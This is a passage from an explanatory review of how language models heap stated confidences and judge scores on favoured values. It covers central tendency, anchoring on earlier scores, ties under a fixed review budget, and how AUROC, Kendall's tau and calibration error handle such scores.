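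The method matters most when researchers ask whether stated confidence is better than token probability. Earlier studies disagreed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows one reason why. Five open models answered questions from four datasets and stated their confidence, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kim and Kang then kept every answer and stated confidence fixed and calculated the token probability of the same answer after different prompts, including the bare question and the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

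| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.757 |

Stated confidence therefore looks better than token probability in one comparison and worse in the other, although the answers are identical. Changing the prompt shifted the AUROC difference between the two measures by 0.189 on average, more than the 0.145 difference after the bare question. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only clear reversals. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Even asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed stated confidence's average advantage.

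Kim and Kang also tested what stated confidence responds to, by inserting an answer of their choice and letting the model write only the probability. A correct answer got 5.6 points more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. It got more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer got the higher confidence 55% of the time, far below the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers to different questions. Much of that 0.702 may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

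The spelling of an answer had a larger effect. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the dataset's standard form got 11.4 points more confidence than another correct form. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's.

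These effects make it risky to reuse a confidence threshold. Suppose an operator finds that a model's own answers are reliable when it states a confidence of at least 90, then uses the same threshold to check answers from a different model. The other model's answers may get lower confidences because of their source or phrasing, even if they are right just as often. Kim and Kang therefore advise testing confidence scores with the same prompt and source of answers that will be used in practice.

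## Do model judges overuse certain scores?

A model judge usually receives a description of the task, a rubric, the work to score and sometimes a reference answer. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt that describes each score from 1 to 5, then asks for written feedback followed by a whole number.

An unbiased judge's scores need not be spread evenly over the scale, because the quality of the work may not be. For any score, such as 8,

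share of 8s = the sum, over all grades g, of (share of the work that deserves g × chance that the judge gives 8 to such work)

Suppose 60% of one batch of essays deserves an 8 and the judge grades every essay correctly, so 60% of its scores are eights. In a second batch, the essays deserve 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 equally often, and the judge gives 8 to all the essays that deserve it and to half of the others. It again gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% eights. The scores alone can't show whether the judge overuses 8 or the essays deserve it, so most tests compare them with human grades. Those grades are an imperfect standard because people have favourite scores too.

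### Early tests on wide scales

Heaping is easiest to see on a scale with many values. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara had OpenAI models rate summaries from 1 to 100. The models gave scores such as 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring scores, and rarely used the lower part of the scale. When a model rated several qualities in one reply, its earlier scores also influenced the later ones, which is a form of anchoring.

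In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model, apparently GPT-4o-mini, grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. Most of the grades were multiples of 5. No plausible set of essays would deserve many 65s and 70s but hardly any grades in between, so it is clear even without human grades for comparison that the model overused multiples of 5.

The most common grade, 65, is harder to interpret because many of the essays may have been mediocre. But Shaikh and colleagues report that 65 was also the most common score with other datasets and measures, which suggests that the models tend to give it regardless of what they are grading. This tendency isn't universal, since the judges in the earlier study favoured 90 and 95.

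### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

A scale from 0 to 5 has no round numbers where heaping would show, so testing for overused scores requires work of known quality. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, in which people draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Human scorers rate each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The sample had 100 drawings at each score except 0, which had 97. A judge that agreed with the human scorers would therefore use all six scores about equally often.

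GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four models tested, but it gave 1s to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and 4s to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 moved scores toward the middle of the scale even more. This pattern is usually called central tendency, though GPT-5's scores mostly moved by only one point, so they clustered at 1 and 4 rather than in the middle.

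A common measure of agreement, the share of scores within one point of the human score, hides the problem. GPT-5 was that close on 92% of drawings, about the same as a vision model fine-tuned on such drawings (91%), but its average error was larger, at 0.67 points compared with 0.52.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise very good and very bad drawings but avoids the extreme scores. The results at the bottom of the scale fit this well. GPT-5 gave 0s to 35% of the drawings that deserved them and to only two of those that deserved 1s, so it could tell the groups apart but used too strict a threshold for a 0. At the top, however, it gave 5s to 22 of the drawings that deserved them and to 26 of those that deserved 4s. A judge that was only reluctant to give 5s would still give them more often to the better drawings, so GPT-5 apparently couldn't distinguish a 4 from a 5.

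Two changes to the prompt support this reading:

| GPT-5's prompt | Deserved 0, scored 0 | Deserved 5, scored 5 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| Rubric and 30 scored drawings | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Rubric without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The 30 examples, five for each score, more than doubled accuracy at the top of the scale, where GPT-5 seems to have lacked a clear standard for a 5. They helped much less at the bottom. Removing the medical terms made the scores worse, so it is unlikely that GPT-5 avoided extreme scores to avoid making a diagnosis. The shift toward middle scores also appeared in a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

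The researchers suggest that human annotators dislike extreme ratings and that preference training passes this on to the models, but they did not test the idea.

### What the ends of a scale do to scores

A judge's average scores would move somewhat towards the middle of the scale even if it favoured no particular score. Suppose a judge on a scale from 1 to 10 makes errors of −1, 0 and +1 equally often. For work that deserves a 10, these errors would produce scores of 9, 10 and 11, but the judge has to give 10 instead of 11, so its average is 9.67. Likewise, its average for work that deserves a 1 is 1.33. The judge still gives a 10 to two thirds of the work that deserves one, but an auditor who looked only at the averages might conclude that it avoids the extremes.

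This effect can't account for all of GPT-5's errors. If errors are as likely to go up as down, at least half the drawings that deserve a 5 should get one, because upward errors can't go past 5. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 scored only 22% of drawings correctly at the top and 35% at the bottom. With the 30 examples, it scored 52% correctly at the top, which is compatible with balanced errors, but 41% at the bottom, which is still too low. The fine-tuned vision model, which faced the same limits, moved 25.6% of the drawings towards the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The limits of the scale and ordinary difficulty in judging drawings may therefore explain much of GPT-5's inward movement, but probably not all of it.

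The ends of the scale can also make a uniform bias look selective. Suppose a judge gives every long answer two extra points, up to a maximum of 10. A weak answer that deserves a 5 gets a 7, but a strong answer that deserves a 9 gets only a 10. An auditor would measure a bonus of two points for weak answers and one for strong answers, and might conclude that the judge favours length mainly when the answer is poor.

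Rounding to whole numbers has a similar effect away from the ends. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing models' answers on rating scales, gives an example with a hidden score of 2.2 and a boundary of 2.5 between the answers 2 and 3. Two features of the prompt each add 0.2. Either one alone raises the hidden score to 2.4, which still rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The features therefore seem to matter only in combination, even though their effects on the hidden score just add up. The paper's statistical test reported a combined effect in 8 or 9 of 45 artificial datasets that had none built in. The test was working correctly, because rounding had created real combined effects in the final answers.

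A judge that avoids the bottom score can reverse a study's result. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, subtracts a model's average score in control conversations from its average in test conversations. One judge's control scores averaged 0.289, while those of a second judge, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.207. The higher control scores left less room for the test conversations to score above them, and the number of negative differences rose from 1 to 8 out of 24.

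The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. *CoMPASS* attributes the second judge's avoidance of 0 to a clause meant for one part of the rubric but which the judge applied to all of it, so the avoidance probably isn't a numeric prior either.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

If a judge's scores depended only on the answers, they would stay the same however the prompt presented the rubric. Li and colleagues tested this with five judges at a temperature of 0. Their standard prompt described the scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order. They changed the order, replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a score of 5. The table shows the share of scores that changed on their largest dataset, which has 2,780 responses.

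| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

Most changes were small. When descending order changed one of GPT-4o's scores, the score moved by 1.2 points on average. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584, so the changed scores were not generally worse.

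Some of these scores might have changed even without an edit to the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven other judges twice with identical prompts, also at a temperature of 0. Depending on the judge and the dataset, the second run reproduced between 64% and 98% of the scores. Li and colleagues do not report such a baseline for their judges, so the table probably overstates the effect of the edits.

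The last column measures something different from the others, because a reference answer gives the judge new information about what a good response looks like. A changed score may therefore be a correction. Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 produced some of the highest correlations with human scores. But when the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores close to it. This looks like anchoring, but the text of the reference answer changed along with its score, so the number may not have caused the effect.

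The judges also favoured certain scores. DeepSeek V3 gave a 5 to more than half the responses, GPT-4o leaned towards 4, and Mistral Small gave more 4s than the human raters did. Changing the order or the labels altered many individual scores but left the overall distributions much the same for every judge except Qwen3 8B. Because GPT-4o's preference largely persisted when letters or Roman numerals replaced the digits, it is more likely to be a preference for the second-best grade than for the digit 4.

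Judges often seem to favour high grades when they score text. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* likewise found that judges' ratings bunched near the top of the scale and often tied, and the scores from the tuned judges described earlier clustered near 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. This isn't true of every task, since GPT-5 gave too few of the highest scores to the clock drawings.

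The choice of scale also affects scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied the number of points, whether the scale was continuous, and whether it was centred on zero. Changing one of these features shifted normalised scores by about 0.10 and moved about 20% of texts into a different category.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

Many systems ask a judge to score a piece of work again after a revision, and the earlier score may still be in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what this does. They used 20 fixed texts of fairly good quality, divided equally among summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

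- the prompt said nothing about earlier attempts
- the prompt said that the text was a revision
- the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

Four temperatures and 100 calls for each combination brought the total to 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. The texts never changed, so a judge that assessed only the text would give the same average in every condition. The table compares the third condition with the first. A text passed if it scored at least 4.

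| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell clearly for most of the judges, and only Llama 3.1 8B's change was indistinguishable from zero. Because there were many evaluations, the averages for these 20 texts are very precise, but they are a weak guide to other texts. With a different selection of texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14 points. The effect also varied by task, from 0.05 points for code reviews to 0.34 for factual answers.

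It is less clear that the earlier score itself influenced the judges' scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the token probabilities for a few combinations of model and text. Adding the block of information about earlier attempts shifted the probabilities substantially, but varying the score within it made comparatively little difference. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the judges may have responded to the block as a sign that the text had already failed. In that case, earlier scores of 1 and 3.9 would have much the same effect. Testing higher earlier scores, such as 4.8, would help to settle this, because they should raise the new scores if the judges are anchoring.

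A test on company data, in which the judges chose a category instead of a score, gives better evidence of a pull towards a particular answer. Giving the judges an earlier wrong label changed 10.2% of their correct judgements to that label and prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made.

Anchoring can look like heaping if the same number appears in every prompt, for example because the instructions include a sample reply with a score of 7. Suppose seven essays would otherwise get scores from 4 to 10, and the sample pulls each score two thirds of the way towards it:

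| | Scores after rounding |
|---|---|
| No sample score | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Sample score of 7 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 |
| Sample score of 4 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 |

The third row shows that the cluster moves with the sample score, whereas it would stay at 7 if the judge simply favoured that number. The second row alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the judge favours 7. The same mistake can arise with a chain of judges. If the first judge favours 7 and passes its scores to the second, the second judge's scores may cluster near 7 even if it doesn't favour any number.

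### Does the work deserve an 8?

The simplest way to check whether a judge overuses 8 is to have a person regrade a random sample of the items it scored 8, without seeing the judge's scores. In the first batch of essays at the start of this section, the person would give every sampled essay an 8. In the second, the person would give an 8 to only a third of them (0.2 ÷ 0.6) and split the rest evenly among 6, 7, 9 and 10. If the person gave nearly all the sampled essays a 7, the judge would be too lenient by a point, which is miscalibration rather than heaping.

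Another option is to include work of known quality, as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) did with answers known to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges gave the right answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The judges could therefore use the ends of the scale, and their scores in the first test were closer to the middle largely because they lacked information about which answers were right. A tester who finds a cluster of 8s should check whether the judge had enough information to justify other scores before blaming a favoured number.

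Reversing the scale requires no human grades. Kim and colleagues reversed a rubric so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, then converted the new scores back. On a scale from 1 to 10, this means subtracting each score from 11. A judge that gives an essay an 8 on its merits should give it a 3 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 8, but a judge that writes 8 out of habit will write 8 again, which converts to 3.

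Judges also contradict themselves when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues subtracted the agreement after reversal from the agreement between two identical runs. These are some of the results for 1,600 news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Judge | Agreement, identical runs | Agreement after reversal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
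| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally reliable after reversal. But Gemma almost always gives the same answer when the prompt stays the same, so the reversal must have caused most of its disagreements. Across seven judges and five datasets, agreement fell by more than two points in 30 of 35 cases.

For six of the seven judges, the fall was smallest for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the original article, and largest for coherence or relevance. This fits the idea that a prior has more influence when the evidence is vague. Kim and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but only as a hypothesis, because some of their other results don't follow the pattern.

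A fall in agreement doesn't prove that a judge has a favoured number. The judge may instead have mixed up the direction of the scale, since scales on which 1 is the best score are unusual. To tell which has happened, a tester has to look at the numbers the judge wrote before the conversion. A judge with a favoured number will keep writing it for good and bad work alike, while one that has mixed up the direction will give high numbers to good work and low numbers to bad work.

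When several judges have scored the same work, a statistical model can separate strictness from a preference for one score. The 12 judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* differed in strictness by up to 219 points on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and updating a judge to a new version shifted its strictness by as much as 133 points. A change in the number of 8s could easily come from such a shift in strictness.

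*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which researchers also use for human examiners. Its formula implies that

log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − strictness − threshold for k

where quality refers to the system under test, difficulty to the task and strictness to the judge. The threshold is how good the work has to be before k becomes more likely than the score below it. Suppose quality minus difficulty is 1.5, and only 7, 8 and 9 are plausible:

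| Judge | Strictness | Threshold for 8 | Threshold for 9 | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Chance of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Stricter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Favours 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15% | 69% | 15% |

A stricter judge gives lower scores throughout, whereas a judge that favours 8 gives that score to work of widely varying quality, because its threshold for reaching 8 is low and its threshold for going above 8 is high. The formula above uses the same thresholds for all judges, so it would treat one judge's favourite score as a feature of the scale. Detecting a judge's favourite requires a version of the formula with separate thresholds for each judge, and enough work near each threshold to estimate it.

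## When does heaping damage thresholds, rankings and metrics?

A judge that overuses 8 can still be useful, depending on how people use its scores. Rounding hardly affects the average accuracy of thousands of forecasts, but it can make the choice of which 100 cases to review arbitrary.

### The average cost of rounding

If an event has probability p and a model reports r, the expected Brier score worsens by (p − r)², as in the forecasting example above. Suppose the model rounds to the nearest multiple of w and the probabilities are spread evenly over the scale. The error e = r − p is then equally likely to take any value from −w/2 to w/2, so the average penalty is

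(1/w) × ∫ e² de, from −w/2 to w/2, = w²/12

| Rounding | w | Largest penalty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest 5 points | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| To the nearest 10 points | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| To the midpoint of seven equal categories | 0.14 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| To the midpoint of three equal categories | 0.33 | 0.0278 | 0.0093 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25, so an extra 0.0002 is negligible.

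The formula assumes that the unrounded forecast is right on average. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 real forecasts of world events from a tournament. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recorded how much the Brier score rose on each question. The table shows the average rise.

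| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven categories | Three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% |

Rounding therefore reduces the accuracy of the best forecasters far more. The superforecasters' average percentage increases in score look extreme partly because a small increase is a large percentage of a score near zero. Their median increase with seven categories was 10.2%. Most of their lost accuracy came from rounding forecasts near 0% or 100%. For ordinary forecasters, rounding these extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, probably because it pulled overconfident forecasts towards the middle.

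Even seven categories are much coarser than multiples of 5, which made up about three quarters of the original forecasts. A model that rounds its forecasts to the nearest 5 points should lose very little accuracy on average, but this doesn't apply to a model that writes 95% regardless of the evidence.

### Are round numbers more honest?

Round numbers can also be preferable. A forecast of 83% suggests that the forecaster can tell 83% from 82%, while 80% is easier to recognise as an estimate. Round numbers can also be easier to use. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave people news stories with either exact or rounded figures. Those who read the rounded figures later came closer to the exact values than those who had read the exact values.

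But a round number indicates imprecision only if the forecaster rounds more when less certain. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found little evidence that US professionals do this when they forecast inflation and unemployment. In the life-expectancy test described earlier, Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o gave only multiples of 5, whether the question was easy or hard, so the roundness of their answers couldn't indicate how certain they were.

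The timing of the rounding also matters. A program can store 83% and display "about 80%", but if the model writes 80%, nobody can recover the 83%. Errors from early rounding can build up in later calculations. If three independent steps each have a 12% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.17%. Rounding each to 10% first gives 0.10%, which is about 40% too low.

### Rare events

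Rare events are the exception, as in the insurer's case above. If a model reports 1% for an event with a probability of 0.1%, its estimate is ten times too high, but the Brier penalty is only 0.009², or about 0.00008. That is less than half the average penalty from rounding to the nearest 5 points.

Suppose a check costs $5 and prevents a $1,000 loss if the event would otherwise have happened. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above 0.5%. If a model reports 1% for each of a million cases, an operator would check them all. If the true rate is 0.1%, the operator would spend $5 million to prevent $1 million in losses.

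A whole-number percentage scale makes such errors unavoidable, because the only choices near 0.1% are 0% and 1%. Reporting 0% is closer, but it rules the event out. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, reflects this better than the Brier score. Its penalty is −ln(the probability given to what happened), which is infinite if an event forecast at 0% occurs. Reporting 1% instead of 0.1% adds about 40 times as much to the average penalty as reporting 50.9% instead of 50%, although both errors are 0.9 points.

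### Ties and a fixed review budget

Heaping does more serious damage when someone has to choose between cases with the same score. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 transcripts from 1 to 10, and people have time to review 100:

| Score | Transcripts | Harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 | 400 | 40 |
| Lower (all the same score, for simplicity) | 9,540 | 30 |

A cut-off at 9 sends 60 transcripts to review and leaves 40 of the 100 places unused, while a cut-off at 8 sends 460, so no cut-off sends exactly 100. The operator can fill the 40 places from the 400 transcripts that scored 8, but based on the scores alone, the choice is random and each transcript has a 10% chance of review.

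On average, the reviewers find 30 harmful transcripts among the top 60 and 4 among the other 40, for a total of 34. The 4 could easily be 1 or 7 by chance. If the monitor had ranked the 400 correctly, the reviewers would have found 70 harmful transcripts in total.

Software may break ties by list position, so people might review only the transcripts from the start of the week. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) shows how much the tie-breaking rule can matter. A judge picked the best of eight attempts to transcribe a table. Its picks achieved 14.2% of the possible improvement when ties went to the earliest attempt, 6.1% when they went to the latest and 19.1% when they were broken at random. The test covered only 40 tables, and none of the three results was clearly better than ignoring the judge.

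### How common are harmful ties?

The chance that two randomly chosen cases have the same score is the sum of the squares of each score's share of the cases. For the ten confidences in the example near the start, this is 0.4² + 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.26. Dividing 1 by this chance gives the effective number of scores, which is the number of equally common scores that would produce as many ties. Here it is 3.8, although the model used five different scores.

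*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to three judges that scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Each judge used 33 to 37 different values, but the effective number was only 7 to 10. For 40% to 47% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the highest score, so the choice between them was random.

A tie is correct if the two cases are equally good. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that human scores tied on 42% to 53% of pairs of translations, mostly because neither translation had any errors. But model judges also give equal scores to cases they can tell apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, whereas the reference scores tied in only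 16.1%. Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to pick the better answer in 3,662 pairs where its scores had tied but the reference scores had not. Its choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time, and 94.1% when the reference scores were far apart.

Choosing at random between tied cases doesn't always do much harm. Gondara and colleagues also had one judge select responses using different kinds of score, then trained small models on the selections. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the top score was tied for 78% of prompts, but the models trained on those selections were not clearly worse than those trained on selections from 0–100 scores. The experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points, but the result is plausible because many different sets of good examples can train a model about equally well. The reviewers in the example above have a harder task because they need to find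 particular transcripts, and most of those that scored 8 are harmless.

### A stable ranking can hide an unstable choice

Some tests suggest that ties hardly matter. *Street-Level AI* (2025) ranked households by their scores on assessment tools and broke the ties at random ten times. Any two of the resulting rankings had a correlation above 0.98.

A correlation over the whole ranking can be that high even if the choice at the top is mostly luck. Suppose a monitor gives each score from 1 to 10 to exactly 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts. If there are n cases in equal groups of t tied cases, two random ways of breaking the ties give rankings with a correlation of

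1 − (t² − 1) ÷ (n² − 1)

which is 0.99 here. But if people review only the top 100, each ranking takes them from the 1,000 transcripts that scored 10, and the two sets share only about 10 transcripts. Ties are therefore a minor problem for someone who wants a rough order of all the cases, and a major one for someone who can act on only a few.

### How metrics count ties

AUROC, as noted earlier, gives half credit for ties:

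AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

The half is the average score for choosing between the two at random. Leaving out the second term can change the result greatly when scores are heaped. In a worked example with a yes-or-no test, Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, got 0.364 without the term and 0.604 with it. Most of the statistical software he checked included it, but one Stata command did not. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a paper on stated confidence, prints the formula without the term, which would give a model that always wrote 95 a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

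Counting ties as correct causes the opposite problem by inflating agreement. A judge that gave every response a 9 would reach 100%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports agreement of up to 92.6% when ties count as correct, far above the figure when they don't.

Even with half credit, AUROC can hide the problem with the review budget. In the example with 100 harmful transcripts, compare the original monitor with one that puts the 400 transcripts in the right order:

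| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful transcripts found in 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 transcripts tie at 8 | 0.835 | 34 |
| The 400 are in the right order | 0.842 | 70 |

AUROC compares every harmful transcript with every harmless one, and most of the 9,900 harmless transcripts have low scores. Breaking the ties at 8 affects few of these comparisons but nearly half of the reviews.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and its versions treat ties differently. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third. Tau-a divides 2 by the three pairs, which gives 0.67. Tau-b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties and gives 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.82, although a selector breaking the tie at random would pick A only half the time. For one judge, Gondara and colleagues found that tau-b was higher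 for accept-or-reject verdicts (0.548) than for 0–100 scores (0.515), even though the scores picked a top-rated response for 61% of prompts and the verdicts for only 51%.

Heaping can even inflate a judge's measured quality. If all the translations of a sentence get the same score, tau-b is undefined, and evaluators usually leave the sentence out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded an automatic translation metric's scores into a few wide categories, more sentences dropped out, many of them hard to judge, and the average correlation rose sharply. They recommend counting the pairs that a judge orders or ties correctly. That measure suits a test of whether a judge recognises equal quality, but tau-a is better for selection, where someone still has to choose between tied cases.

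### Why recalibration can't separate tied cases

Recalibration uses past cases to replace each score with a more accurate one. In the review example, it would turn an 8 into a 10% chance of harm, because 40 of the 400 transcripts were harmful. This is useful, since the operator can now judge whether reviewing all 400 is worth the cost. But every transcript that scored 8 gets the same 10%. Whatever function f the operator applies to the scores,

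if score A = score B, then f(score A) = f(score B)

If f always gives higher scores higher outputs, it doesn't change the order of the other cases either. AUROC depends only on this order, so it stays the same, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out.

Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, never reverses the order of two scores, but it can create more ties by merging neighbouring ones. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) used it on a research assistant's confidences. The calibration error fell by about half, from 0.325 to 0.164, but a measure of how well the confidences filtered out wrong answers barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better). Recalibration mostly corrected the level of the confidences without improving their order.

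*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which confidence scores are perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Recalibrating a model that wrote 95 for every answer would produce this case. Separating correct answers from incorrect ones would take information that the scores don't contain.

### Gaps between thresholds

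Heaping also leaves an operator with few thresholds to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3 32B label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. It used only eight values, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. If an operator rejected the 23.6% of sentences with the lowest confidences, accuracy on the rest was 97.9%. An operator who needed at least 98% had to move to the next value and reject 39.7%, about 140 more sentences. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose using token probabilities to fill such gaps.

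The gaps also affect comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of cases rejected and use the area under the curve as a score. Linear interpolation joins the available points with straight lines. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its current level until the next real threshold. The choice changed the ranking of five ways to measure Qwen3 32B's confidence, averaged over four datasets:

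| Source of the confidence | Linear area (rank) | Stepwise area (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

The method that fell from first to last uses the share of four answers that agree. That share can take at most four values, so the small number of values isn't due to numeric priors. Token probabilities hardly ever tie, so the area under their curve didn't change.

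A model that states 95% confidence for every case and is right on 70% of them shows why the linear method is misleading. The only real point on its curve is 70% accuracy with nothing rejected, and by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy with everything rejected. A straight line between the two gives an area of (0.7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.85, although identical confidences can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. The stepwise method gives an area of 0.70, consistent with the 70% accuracy that would remain if cases were rejected at random.

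The straight line is less misleading between two real thresholds, because an operator could reject some of the tied cases at random. Accuracy would then rise, on average, along a curve slightly below the line. But a fixed cut-off keeps or rejects all the tied cases together, so the stepwise curve correctly describes what it can do.

### Empty bins in calibration error

Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

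ECE = the sum, over all bins, of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Empty bins add nothing to the calibration error, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) omits them from its formula. If a model writes only 90, 95 and 100, at least eight of the ten bins are empty. A low error then shows that the model is calibrated near the top of the scale, but not that a confidence of 40% would be reliable.

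Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 100 answers and gets all of them right, then states 100% confidence in another 100 and gets 95 right. With ten bins, both groups fall in the bin from 90% to 100%, where confidence and accuracy both average 97.5%, so the calibration error is 0. With 20 bins, the groups fall in separate bins and the error is 0.05.

The same problem occurs with real data. For GPT-5.2's confidences on general-knowledge questions, Dai and Wang report an error of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. When they used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, the error fell to 0.051. Such bins are never empty, but a large group of answers at 95% confidence has to be split arbitrarily between several of them.

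When confidences are heaped, a tester often doesn't need bins. GPT-5.2 used about 20 different confidence values, so a tester can list the number of answers and the accuracy at each one.

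## What does this do to automated monitoring?

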